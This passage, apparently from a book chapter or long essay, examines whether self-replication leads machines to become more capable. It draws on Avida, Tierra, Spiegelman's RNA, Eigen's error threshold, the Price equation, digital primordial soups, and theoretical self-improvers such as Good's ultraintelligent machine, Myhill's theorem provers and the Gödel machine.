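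The simpler programs won because they reproduce faster. The full program, given in Hasegawa's *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping* (2015), has 644 instructions, half of them tape, and needs 52,218 steps to reproduce. He recorded 128 steps to translate one instruction from the tape and 34 to copy one, so translation takes almost four-fifths of the total. A program that skips translation leaves more offspring, and Avida imposes no immediate penalty for losing the code. By default, Avida's programs can copy themselves with as few as 15 instructions. McMullin and Hasegawa considered the change essentially irreversible and planned to add conditions that would favor programs with a code.

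Hasegawa also examined how single mutations affect the original program. The program has 644 places, each of which can hold any of 28 instructions, so 17,388 single mutations are possible. *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer* (Hasegawa and McMullin, 2013) reported that the vast majority of these mutants were infertile and a minority were fertile. Some remained unclassified because the analysis tool followed only one line of descent from each mutant. The thesis extended the analysis to further generations, again found mostly infertile mutants, and found no elaboration of the code.

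These experiments give a concrete example of what McMullin cautioned about. The programs had a tape, heritable variation and even a code that could change, yet in Avida the easiest evolutionary path led to a simpler way of copying. The experiments cover only a few hand-built programs in two artificial worlds, so they don't show that von Neumann's architecture is a poor basis for evolution in general. Living cells use a very similar architecture.

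### The error threshold

Errors supply variation, but they also destroy descriptions that already work. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a description can be before errors build up faster than selection removes them.

Suppose a tape has L digits, and the copier gets each digit right with probability q. The chance of a perfect copy is then q^L. Suppose also that machines with the original tape leave σ times as many offspring as machines with altered tapes. The original tape can hold its place in the population only if this advantage makes up for the faulty copies, which means that σ × q^L must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms, and assuming that errors are rare, gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

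L_max ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

With σ = 10 and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per digit, L_max is 2.3 / 0.0001, or about 23,000 digits. If the tape has 20,000 digits, about 13.5 per cent of copies are perfect. Ten times that is 1.35, which is above 1, so the original survives. If the tape has 30,000 digits, only 5 per cent of copies are perfect. Ten times that is 0.5, so its mutants gradually displace the original, even though it is by far the best replicator.

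Copying more accurately raises the limit on tape length more than increasing the original's advantage does. Making errors ten times rarer allows a tape ten times as long, whereas raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit. If the original has no advantage (σ = 1), the limit is zero, so without selection a line that copies with errors can't keep the description it started with, let alone improve it.

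The formula simplifies by treating all altered tapes as equally inferior and ignoring the rare error that restores the original. Many real changes are harmless, so L is better understood as the number of digits that matter. For the parcel sorters, an error rate of 1 in 100,000 and σ = 10 give a limit of about 230,000 digits. The tape with 10,000 digits for D is well within this limit, but the tape with 810,000, which had the most room for heritable variation, is far beyond it unless most of those digits don't matter.

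A language model trained repeatedly on text from its predecessors can lose variety and deteriorate within a few generations, which researchers call model collapse. AlphaZero, by contrast, improved by training on its own games. By analogy with Eigen's threshold, self-training works only as long as corrections arrive faster than errors accumulate. This is a reasonable general principle, and it points to a real difference between the two cases, since the rules of the game determined whether AlphaZero had won, whatever its network predicted.

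The mathematics doesn't carry over to neural networks, however. A neural network has no digits that a copier gets right or wrong at a fixed rate, and no original sequence that selection preserves. Training is meant to change most of its numbers at every step. L, q and σ therefore have no meaning here, and the formula can't be used to predict how many rounds of self-training a model can go through before it collapses. Sampling also explains model collapse more simply. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, and its successor trains on 1,000 of those sentences, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the expression.

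Training a successor is a different process from copying a model. Copying a model's file reproduces every digit, and routine checks catch the rare error, so Eigen's threshold puts no practical limit on how many copies people can make. For the same reason, the copies have no heritable variation for selection to act on.

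## Selection: why the best replicator need not be the most capable machine

Selection happens when copies differ and pass their differences on, and the designs that leave more copies become more common in the population. It acts on fitness, the number of copies a machine leaves. A machine may leave more copies because it works better, but also because it takes fewer resources to build, is quicker to copy, or can use its neighbors' equipment.

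### The Price equation

Around 1970 the American scientist George Price found an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is any trait we can measure, such as capability, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A machine's fitness w is the number of machines it contributes to the next generation, counting itself if it is still running. The average fitness is w̄.

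The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if machines with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by w̄ means that only relative success matters. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, illustrates this with an imaginary "Frodo gene" whose carrier saves its whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because animals without it benefit just as much.

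The second term is the effect of changes during copying. Δz is the difference between a machine and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents. Multiplying by w gives parents with many offspring more weight.

For exact copies of a single design, both terms are zero. Every machine has the same z, so z can't covary with fitness, even if some machines leave more copies because they happen to have more spare parts within reach. Every offspring matches its parent, so Δz is zero, and so the average z stays the same however fast N grows.

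Now suppose there are two designs of parcel sorter, with 100 machines of each. The simple design has a capability of 10 and leaves two copies. The other has a capability of 20, but its elaborate label reader takes so long to build that it leaves only one. The average capability is 15 and the average fitness is 1.5. Copying is exact, so the second term is zero, and the first is:

Cov(w, c)/w̄ = (E(wc) − w̄c̄)/w̄ = (20 − 22.5)/1.5 ≈ −1.7

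Average capability falls from 15 to 13.3 in one generation. A direct count gives the same answer, since there are now 200 machines with a capability of 10 and 100 with a capability of 20. After ten generations the simple sorters outnumber the others by 1,024 to 1, and the average is 10.01.

If the better sorters left two copies and the simple ones left one, the average would rise to 16.7 in the first generation and then approach 20. It could never pass 20 unless copying introduced new designs, because selection only changes the mix of existing ones.

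Those changes do more harm than good on average. In the earlier example of random changes to the label reader's description, 29 in 100 made the reader worse and 1 in 100 made it better. Suppose that one copy in ten has such a change, and that each improvement adds one correctly read label per 100 and each harmful change subtracts one. The second term is then 0.1 × (1 − 29)/100 = −0.028 labels per generation. The sorters improve only if selection adds more than 0.028, which requires better readers to leave noticeably more copies.

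### When only copying counts

Sol Spiegelman's group at the University of Illinois made RNA molecules compete on copying speed. They used Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and has an RNA genome, which an enzyme called a replicase copies. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman mixed the RNA and the enzyme with raw materials in a test tube. They then repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, at intervals short enough to favor the strands that finished copying first.

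At the start, the RNA could direct a cell to make complete viruses. By the 74th transfer it had lost 83 per cent of its genome and could no longer do this, but it was copying much faster. The experimenters supplied the enzyme, so a strand did not need the genes for the enzyme or the virus's coat, and strands without them finished sooner. Defrancesco's *Evolution at Warp Speed* describes the result as a "miniversion" of the genome that copied itself with "super efficiency". Under other conditions, Spiegelman's group obtained strands resistant to chemicals that interfere with copying, so selection could also produce a new ability when copying depended on it.

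Thomas Ray's Tierra, described in 1991, gave similar results with software. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) explains that Tierra's programs have no goals, but each can read and change nearby memory. Ray started with a hand-written program of 80 instructions that copied itself. Shorter programs soon spread because they took less time to copy. Some were parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost the copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. A parasite can't reproduce alone, so by that measure it is less capable than its host, but while hosts are plentiful it leaves more offspring. The smallest program that could still copy itself unaided had 22 instructions.

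Evolution in Tierra produced shorter programs and also hosts that resisted the parasites. The physicist Christoph Adami, quoted in *Digital Evolution*, called Tierra "a proof of concept" that computer programs can evolve. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics interesting but limited.

Nils Barricelli had found the limits of pure copying much earlier. He worked through his first system by hand on graph paper. In it, a number n copied itself n squares to the left or right, and a different number appeared wherever two copies landed on the same square. The rules included both competition for space and mutation, but the numbers adapted only until they reached a stable state, and the system never got beyond "plain numbers".

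Barricelli ran his second system, with its cooperating groups, on a computer in Princeton from 1953. *From Idea to Reality* reports that different kinds of group dominated in turn over thousands of generations. When he made successful groups from different runs compete, he concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive. They had improved, but only at surviving among other number patterns. He then wondered whether he could select for a task he chose.

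### When a task earns copies

Barricelli chose the game Tac Tix as the task. The winner took the contested square, so skill led directly to more copies, but skill rose in only some of the runs. *From Idea to Reality* mentions a later criticism that the game stayed fixed while the players evolved, which limited what they could become. In 1987 Barricelli proposed letting the organisms evolve structures such as membranes to control their surroundings, instead of playing a game he had specified.

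Avida, the system in which von Neumann's architecture degenerated into direct copying, has given much clearer results. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created it in 1993 and gave programs extra processor time for completing computational tasks. The extra time lets a program copy itself faster, so the experimenters can decide which abilities increase fitness.

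In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves. They chose a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks every position where they agree. Avida's programs have only one built-in logic operation, NAND, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement. The shortest EQU program the team could write had 19 instructions.

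Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program with 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Mutations could change those 35 without stopping reproduction, much like mutations in the D section of von Neumann's tape. Programs could earn extra processor time by performing any of nine functions. The easiest two doubled a program's speed, the harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The team then removed some of these rewards to see which ones mattered.

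| Functions that earned processor time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

In the last row, EQU still had its large reward, but no program ever performed it. The programs in those populations tended to get shorter and reproduce faster, as Spiegelman's RNA had. As a result, each population produced more designs, about 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. The extra copies and variants didn't lead to EQU, because selection didn't favor the intermediate steps.

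One successful population shows why those steps mattered. The team traced its winning line of descent mutation by mutation and found that EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first program with EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to perform it, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. The step just before EQU appeared destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half, but when the team reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

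Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, and that their experiment confirmed this. That is a fair defense of Darwin, but a person had still decided which abilities counted and how much each was worth. Avida's programs became more capable because the reward scheme made Cov(w, c) positive at every level of difficulty.

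### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky's essay is a response to a prediction by Perry Metzger that natural selection will continue into the indefinite future, since limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky's objection is that this doesn't say how much pressure there will be. He argues that selection produces complex adaptations only if all of the following hold over many generations:

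- the things in question replicate;
- they vary substantially in their characteristics;
- they vary substantially in how much they reproduce;
- characteristics and reproduction remain correlated;
- offspring inherit characteristics accurately enough to preserve them over long periods;
- new births often replace a large part of the population.

Corporations compete, sometimes spin off new firms and sometimes die, but a spin-off inherits little from its parent. By one argument, if a firm no longer resembles its great-great-grandparent, anything selection achieved more than four generations ago has been lost. DNA is copied far more faithfully, with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation. People design most of a corporation's complex features, and bankruptcy removes some of the failures. This process doesn't build a design out of many small inherited changes, as evolution does.

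Yudkowsky's second example is the nanodevice, an imagined molecular machine that copies itself. Its instructions could be digital and so copied very accurately, but designers could prevent the variation that selection requires. He cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them and the altered device fails outright. Assembly errors outside the instructions might still pass from one device to the next, but he expects them to have a tiny effect on reproduction, such as cutting the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999.

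Even useful variation would take time to spread. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations as the time for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread through a population. This matches a standard approximation, 2 ln(N)/s, for a population of N = 100,000 and an advantage of s = 0.03. A new mutation with that advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, because most are lost in the early generations.

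Replicators that multiply without limit run out of material much sooner. A nanodevice weighing a trillionth of a gram would need only about 132 doublings to equal the mass of the Earth. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that would take a day and a half. Over that time, a variant with a 3 per cent advantage would become about 50 times more common relative to the others. If it began as one device in a million, it would still be only 50 in a million when the material ran out. After that, evolution would require devices to die and free up their atoms, and Yudkowsky notes that diamond machines might last almost indefinitely. He finds this the most frightening thing about runaway nanotechnology, because it could consume the Earth and then never develop into anything interesting.

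A commenter on the essay pointed out that the conditions don't rule out fast and dangerous change. Suppose designers give every device a circuit that stops it from copying after a while, and one device loses the circuit through a mutation. Its descendants keep multiplying after the others have stopped, so they take over in a single round of selection, without any new complex structure. But the mutant is dangerous because it has lost a part, and its descendants are no better than the other devices at anything except continuing to copy.

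### The arms-race reply

One can argue, however, that competition between replicators itself selects for capability. Lenski's team had to reward logic functions, but nobody has to reward gazelles for running fast. Cheetahs catch the slow ones, so faster gazelles leave more young. Slow cheetahs then go hungry, the surviving cheetahs are faster, and gazelles need to be faster again. The covariance between speed and offspring therefore stays positive as both sides improve. If resources are limited, replicators will sooner or later compete, so on this view replication leads to capability.

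The history of life is the best evidence for this view. Life began some 4 billion years ago with simple replicators, and their descendants include animals with eyes, immune systems and brains, though no engineer supplied the descriptions. Several biologists, including Richard Dawkins, John Krebs and Geerat Vermeij, have proposed that arms races helped drive this growth in complexity.

Unlike history, an Avida experiment can be rerun without the arms races. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 populations that evolved alone with 50 that evolved alongside parasites. Each program could obtain resources by performing any of the nine logic functions, and harder functions yielded no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one function with it, and it then took 80 per cent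 of the host's processor time.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. As the arms-race argument predicts, the parasites had taken the place of the experimenters' graded rewards. When the team removed the parasites halfway through, complexity fell, though not all the way back. Zaman and colleagues also started some populations with hosts that could already perform EQU. Without parasites, that ability no longer helped hosts to leave copies, so selection removed it, and these populations declined to about the same low complexity as those that had started with the simplest function.

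However, Zaman and colleagues concluded that a simple arms race was not enough to explain why the hosts became more complex. A host can escape a parasite by switching to a different function, which need not be a harder one, so the two sides could cycle between easy functions forever. Individual parasites prevented this by coming to perform four or five functions each, including ones that hosts had already abandoned. Hosts could no longer escape by returning to old functions and had to find new ones, which were usually harder. To test this explanation, the team repeated the contest with one host and one parasite at a time, keeping only a single successful mutant at each step. Selection then did little to preserve the parasites' old functions, and the hosts ended up no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites.

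Competition therefore raised capability under particular conditions, including a diverse parasite population that kept evolving in response to the hosts. That capability was narrow, since most hosts performed only one function, even if a difficult one. The experimenters had chosen the nine functions in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that an arms race would have continued beyond EQU.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from keeping old opponents. The team evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other, using a language model to propose changes. Programs evolved against a single opponent collectively beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent. When each new program had to compete against all the previous winners,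 later programs did better against human-written opponents they had never faced.

Core War programs can copy themselves in memory as a tactic, but they don't produce the next generation. A search algorithm keeps the better programs and passes them to the language model to modify. An arms race can therefore raise capability even if the competitors don't reproduce.

The biological evidence also has a competing explanation, which the biologist Stephen Jay Gould called the drunkard's walk. A drunk who staggers at random outside a pub eventually reaches the curb, because the pub wall stops him from going the other way. Similarly, life began near the minimum complexity needed to reproduce, so random changes could only spread towards greater complexity. Zaman and colleagues saw this in their populations without parasites, where complexity rose slowly and not very far. The drunkard's walk may account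 for some of the increase in the history of life, but it's a poor explanation for organs as well adapted as the eye. Competition can probably create a lasting demand for capability, as in the arms-race argument, but the shrinking RNA and Tierra's parasites show that we can't infer that it usually does.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida each began with a replicator written by a person. Since 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google have studied what happens without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated them again. A program could overwrite its partner while it ran. The experiment had no task and no measure of success.

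Self-replicating programs took over in about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Replicators were rarely present at the start by chance, since only 3 of 1,000 short runs had a takeover within 128 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. Results varied with the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and none appeared on its own.

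The group has since revised its explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, detected individual replicators before they took over. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs purely at random took 29 million, but this fell to 450,000 when half of the bytes were valid instructions, and to 94,000 with one further adjustment. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially powerful way to find replicators, although replicators need it to spread.

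A program can become a replicator without being able to do anything else. Later replicators sometimes displaced earlier ones, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe successive waves of "more and more capable" replicators in code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. "Capable" here refers to copying, which the later programs did more robustly.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a task to a soup of Z80 programs. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to evaluate. A program that answered correctly was certain to interact with a partner, or almost certain if it was slow, while the others had a 30 per cent chance. Correct answers didn't copy the program, which still had to evolve its own way to replicate.

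Replication and problem-solving both emerged, but at first they conflicted. The earliest successful replicators used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as these replicators spread. A later type needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose after it took over. This type also took over in runs without tasks, because it withstood mutation better, but tasks sped up its spread considerably.

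Programs needed contact between groups to solve harder polynomials. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, at most the 15 simplest tasks could be solved, even with partial credit for near misses. When 5 per cent of interactions were with programs from any of the 32 groups, solutions to easy polynomials could spread and become starting points for harder ones. This resembles Lenski's result, except that the intermediate steps came from neighboring groups.

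The team also ran a version in which the system copied the programs, so they didn't have to replicate themselves. This version solved more of the hard tasks. Every program had all 32 bytes available for arithmetic, and copying was always faithful. Self-replication allowed more varied evolutionary routes to each solution, but it wasn't the source of the problem-solving ability, and it took up space that the solutions could have used.

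In *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), every instruction a program ran used energy. Programs could steal energy from a partner, but a fifth of it was lost in the transfer. Stealing became rare as the programs evolved, because thieves drained the energy they needed for their own copying. When programs could gain extra energy by solving mathematical tasks, they evolved to solve them. This supports part of the arms-race reply, since scarcity alone changed how the replicators treated each other. But their mathematical ability came from tasks the experimenters had set. When the energy supply was uneven, populations whose programs interacted only with neighbors stayed complex, whereas those with random partners collapsed into simpler programs.

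The central question of research on open-ended evolution is whether replicators left to themselves can keep becoming more complex indefinitely. Salzberg and Sayama describe some modest examples in cellular automata, such as worm-shaped patterns whose average length increased over time. In another system, self-copying loops grew until they ran out of room, and then small loops reappeared. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list how much complexity can arise this way as an open question. In all of these systems, abilities beyond copying and surviving appeared reliably only when something in the environment made them advantageous.

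### How long it takes

Even with favorable rewards, growth in capability took thousands of generations. Lenski's Avida runs lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, and more than half of the populations hadn't evolved EQU by the end. In the population the team traced in detail, EQU appeared after roughly 4,400 generations. Cicala and colleagues ran their soups for a million epochs.

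Living organisms can be slower still. In 1988 Lenski began an experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which grow in flasks and compete for a small daily supply of sugar. The experiment's website, The LTEE, reports that the bacteria unexpectedly evolved new ways to live in this simple environment. The best-known is the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along. This ability appeared in only one of the twelve populations, after more than 30,000 generations. Nobody had set it as a task, so its appearance supports the view that competition alone can produce new abilities.

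Physical machines can't run through thousands of generations as quickly as programs on a computer can. If the parcel sorters copied themselves once a day, 15,900 generations would take more than 43 years. Their number would also have to stay roughly constant, as it did in Avida, where each new program replaced an old one. Almost every sorter built in those years would therefore be scrapped, whereas the engineer who redesigned the label reader needed to write only one new tape.

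## Learning and design search: improvement that does not depend on replication

The engineer redesigned the label reader by studying one sorter's mistakes, trying out a new reader, and checking that it misread fewer labels. None of this required a population of sorters, and a machine can follow the same steps whether or not it can copy itself.

### Propose, evaluate, keep or discard

Learning and design search follow the same loop. Something proposes a change, an evaluator judges it, and the system keeps or discards it. The next round starts from what the system has kept. Learning usually changes numbers inside a fixed design, such as the weights of a neural network, while design search changes the design itself.

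*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* writes one round of this loop in symbols. The system at time t is S_t. An updater uses recent experience to generate a set of candidate changes, and an evaluator guides the choice of one of them, Δ*. Committing that change produces the next system:

S_{t+1} = F(S_t, Δ*)

The formula applies whether or not the new system is better than the old one. Any improvement depends on the updater and the evaluator. The formula doesn't contain N, because the loop can run on a single machine.

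The earlier example of the parcel sorters shows what each part contributes. Out of every 100 random changes to the label reader, 1 made it better, 29 made it worse and 70 made no difference. Suppose each helpful change prevents one misread label in 10,000 and each harmful change adds one. The table gives the average result of 100 proposed changes.

| Proposals | Evaluator | Misread labels per 10,000 |
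|---|---|---|
| 1 helpful, 29 harmful | None, so every change stays | 28 more |
| 1 helpful, 29 harmful | Always right | 1 fewer |
| 1 helpful, 29 harmful | Wrong 5% of the time | 0.5 more |
| 10 helpful, 20 harmful | Wrong 5% of the time | 8.5 fewer |

With no evaluator, the sorter quickly gets worse. Even an evaluator that is right 95 per cent of the time accepts more harmful proposals than helpful ones, because harmful proposals are so much more common here. A higher share of helpful proposals solves this problem without any change to the evaluator. The sorter also has to keep the changes it accepts. If it loses each one after the current parcel, it will be no better after 100 rounds than it was at the start.

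Language models have had particular trouble as evaluators. Zhang and colleagues note that Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the models of the time couldn't correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback and often did worse after revising. A model that judges its own work is likely to miss the mistakes it was inclined to make.

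Natural selection is a version of this loop in which changes arise by accident, survival and reproduction test them, and copying preserves the results. Other versions use copying only to store and compare programs. Saving the old program until the new one has passed its tests is sensible, and a search that compares 50 candidates needs 50 versions. But an ordinary file system can make those copies, so no candidate needs to be able to copy itself.

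### Two early learning machines

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956) proposed a machine that would learn arithmetic from worked examples. Each example was a 7-by-10 grid of symbols, and the machine had to fill in any that were missing. With nine possible symbols there are 9^70 different grids, about 6 followed by 66 zeros, so the machine couldn't get far by memorizing whole grids.

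Instead, it would look for small patterns, such as a 1 that always appears underneath another 1 to the right of an equals sign. It would keep the patterns that predicted well, discard the rest, and combine the useful ones into new patterns to test. Solomonoff thought that this last step, making new trial methods out of old successful ones, was the critical problem in all problem solving. This step corresponds to raising the share of helpful proposals in the table above.

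He added that someone could also program such a machine "to work on the problem of improving itself", although he didn't explain how. The simplified machine he described in detail could learn only the most elementary arithmetic. In a note he added to the manuscript in 1980, he wrote that some important difficulties with the model seemed to come from how it scored the usefulness of patterns, so the evaluator was probably the weak part.

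Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, got a loop like this working on a real computer. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. The score was a sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel had two versions play each other. One, called Alpha, adjusted its weights during the game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically so that it would not stay stuck.

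After eight to ten hours of play, Samuel's program was better at checkers than he was, and it had improved without building another machine. However, its features all came from a list that Samuel had written, so it could find better weights for them but could not come up with new features.

Samuel also had to keep the learning process from ruining the evaluator. Alpha adjusted its weights so that its score for a position agreed with the score it got by looking further ahead. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a program could achieve perfect agreement by giving every position the same score, which would make it useless at checkers. Samuel tried to prevent this by giving the number of pieces each side had left a large weight that the program could not change.

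### Good's argument

Samuel's program learned to play checkers but not to write programs. I. J. Good thought the second skill was the important one. In his 1951 review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior if it "could do its own programming".

He developed the idea in a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Yampolskiy quotes. The argument has four steps:

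1. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, so there would be an "intelligence explosion".

The argument is about skill at design and does not involve copying. It would apply to a single machine that built one successor and then shut down. It gives no reason to expect improvement from a trillion copies of a machine that can't design.

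Step 3 is fairly convincing. If people designed the first machine, a better designer should be able to improve on their work. Step 4 is much less certain because it depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose the first machine's design skill is 100 and each successor is 10 per cent more skilled than the last. The tenth successor has a skill of about 259. But if the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before it, skill never passes 120.

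The first case assumes that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation, an assumption the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Yampolskiy reports several reasons why it might be false. One is that the abilities we care about may not correlate with the ability to design better software. Another is J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that an AI might do better to earn money and buy improved hardware and software than to make them itself, because making them would mean competing with specialists such as Intel.

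Good's argument therefore makes a first improvement plausible, but it doesn't show how long the process would continue. That depends on how hard it is to find better designs, which we can't infer from a machine's ability to copy itself.

### Myhill's theorem provers

*Theoretical Background*, a chapter in a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories, raises the question of whether there is any proof that a line of machines that build machines can become successively "better". The mathematician John Myhill had already proved that it can, at least for one narrow ability, in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964).

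Case explains in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that Myhill looked at machines whose offspring are systematic distortions of themselves, such as mirror images, and at machines that deterministically produce a better theorem prover with each generation.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows how such a line is possible. According to the theorem, no consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that a machine proves theorems from a set of axioms T_n. Write Con(T_n) for the statement that these axioms never lead to a contradiction. The machine can't prove Con(T_n), but it can build a successor that has this statement as an extra axiom:

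T_{n+1} = T_n + Con(T_n)

The successor can prove everything its parent can, and also Con(T_n). It can't prove its own consistency, so it builds a successor with one more axiom, and so on forever. If the first machine's axioms are all true statements about whole numbers, so is every axiom its descendants add.

In von Neumann's terms, the machine needs an extra unit that edits the tape before the offspring gets it. This unit applies a fixed rule g, "add the statement that the current axioms are consistent", so that φ(X_{n+1}) = g(φ(X_n)). The machine is no longer a fixed point, since its offspring differs from it, but the process is still deterministic. It needs no selection or testing, because Gödel's theorem guarantees in advance that each successor can prove more than its parent. Myhill remarked that a finite tape could in this way carry an unlimited number of instructions to later generations.

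The gain is real but very narrow, because the new theorems are statements about consistency and their consequences, which anyone who trusted the parent's axioms already had good reason to believe. A successor is no faster at proving ordinary theorems and may well be slower, because it has more axioms to search through. The rule g also stays the same, so the thousandth machine is no better at producing successors than the first.

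The gain doesn't require a line of machines. A single machine could store the rule, work out the axioms of all its would-be descendants in turn, and search for proofs from each set of axioms. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem that any of those descendants could.

Most rules for editing a tape don't improve anything. Myhill's rule leads to better theorem provers only because a mathematician picked one that would. Case showed in 1974 that, for any number n, there are machines whose descendants return to the original design after n + 1 generations. There are also lines in which every machine has the same computing abilities and the nth descendant is sterile. He suggests that genetic engineers could use the second result for pest control, by releasing an organism whose descendants die out after a chosen number of generations.

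### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could find its own rules, and in 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine. He describes it as a "fully self-referential" problem solver that can rewrite itself in any computable way (Schmidhuber, 2009).

One part of the machine's program works on its ordinary problems while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its information about its environment, and a utility function (a formula for scoring possible futures). When the search finds a proof that a particular rewrite of the code has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite.

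A proof that the machine should switch to a rewrite now has to compare switching with continuing to search, which leaves open every other rewrite the machine might find. If the machine only compared the rewrite with its present code, it might accept a small improvement that prevented a much larger one later.

Myhill's machines apply the same rule in every generation, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. One improvement can therefore make the next easier to find. This makes the Gödel machine a design for recursive self-improvement that doesn't involve building a second machine.

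But requiring proof forces the machine to ignore useful rewrites that have no proof. Yampolskiy also mentions Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This makes it difficult for a machine to certify a successor that reasons the same way. Myhill's machines avoid the problem because each successor takes its parent's consistency as an axiom and no machine has to justify its successor.

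Even where a proof exists, finding it may be impractical. To prove that a new label reader would make fewer mistakes, a Gödel machine would need axioms about ink, dirt, lighting and people's handwriting. An engineer would just try the reader on 10,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues observe that current self-improving systems all evaluate their changes with tests on samples of tasks instead of proofs. Tests can be wrong, as in the third row of the table, but they can be run when a proof is impractical.

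### Can a program produce more than it contains?

One objection seems to rule out all such machines: a program cannot output more information than it already contains, so it cannot write a program better than itself.

The first half of this is correct, provided we measure information in a particular way. The algorithmic complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose that a program P takes no input and prints another program, Q. Then a description of P is already nearly a description of Q, because we can get Q by running P:

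K(Q) ≤ K(P) + constant

The constant is the length of a short instruction to run the program and print the result. It is the same for every P and Q.

Now suppose that P₁ prints P₂, which prints P₃, and so on. To describe the nth program, we need only P₁ and the number n. Yampolskiy reports that Matt Mahoney used this kind of reasoning to show that the information in a self-improving program can grow only logarithmically:

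K(P_n) ≤ K(P₁) + O(log n)

The number one million takes 20 binary digits to write, so after a million generations the program contains only about 20 more bits of information than the original, plus a small overhead. This bound applies to Myhill's theorem provers because the original axioms, the rule and the number of generations are enough to describe any of them.

The second half of the objection is mistaken because K measures the length of a description, not how well a machine performs. Capability can rise in at least three ways without violating the bound.

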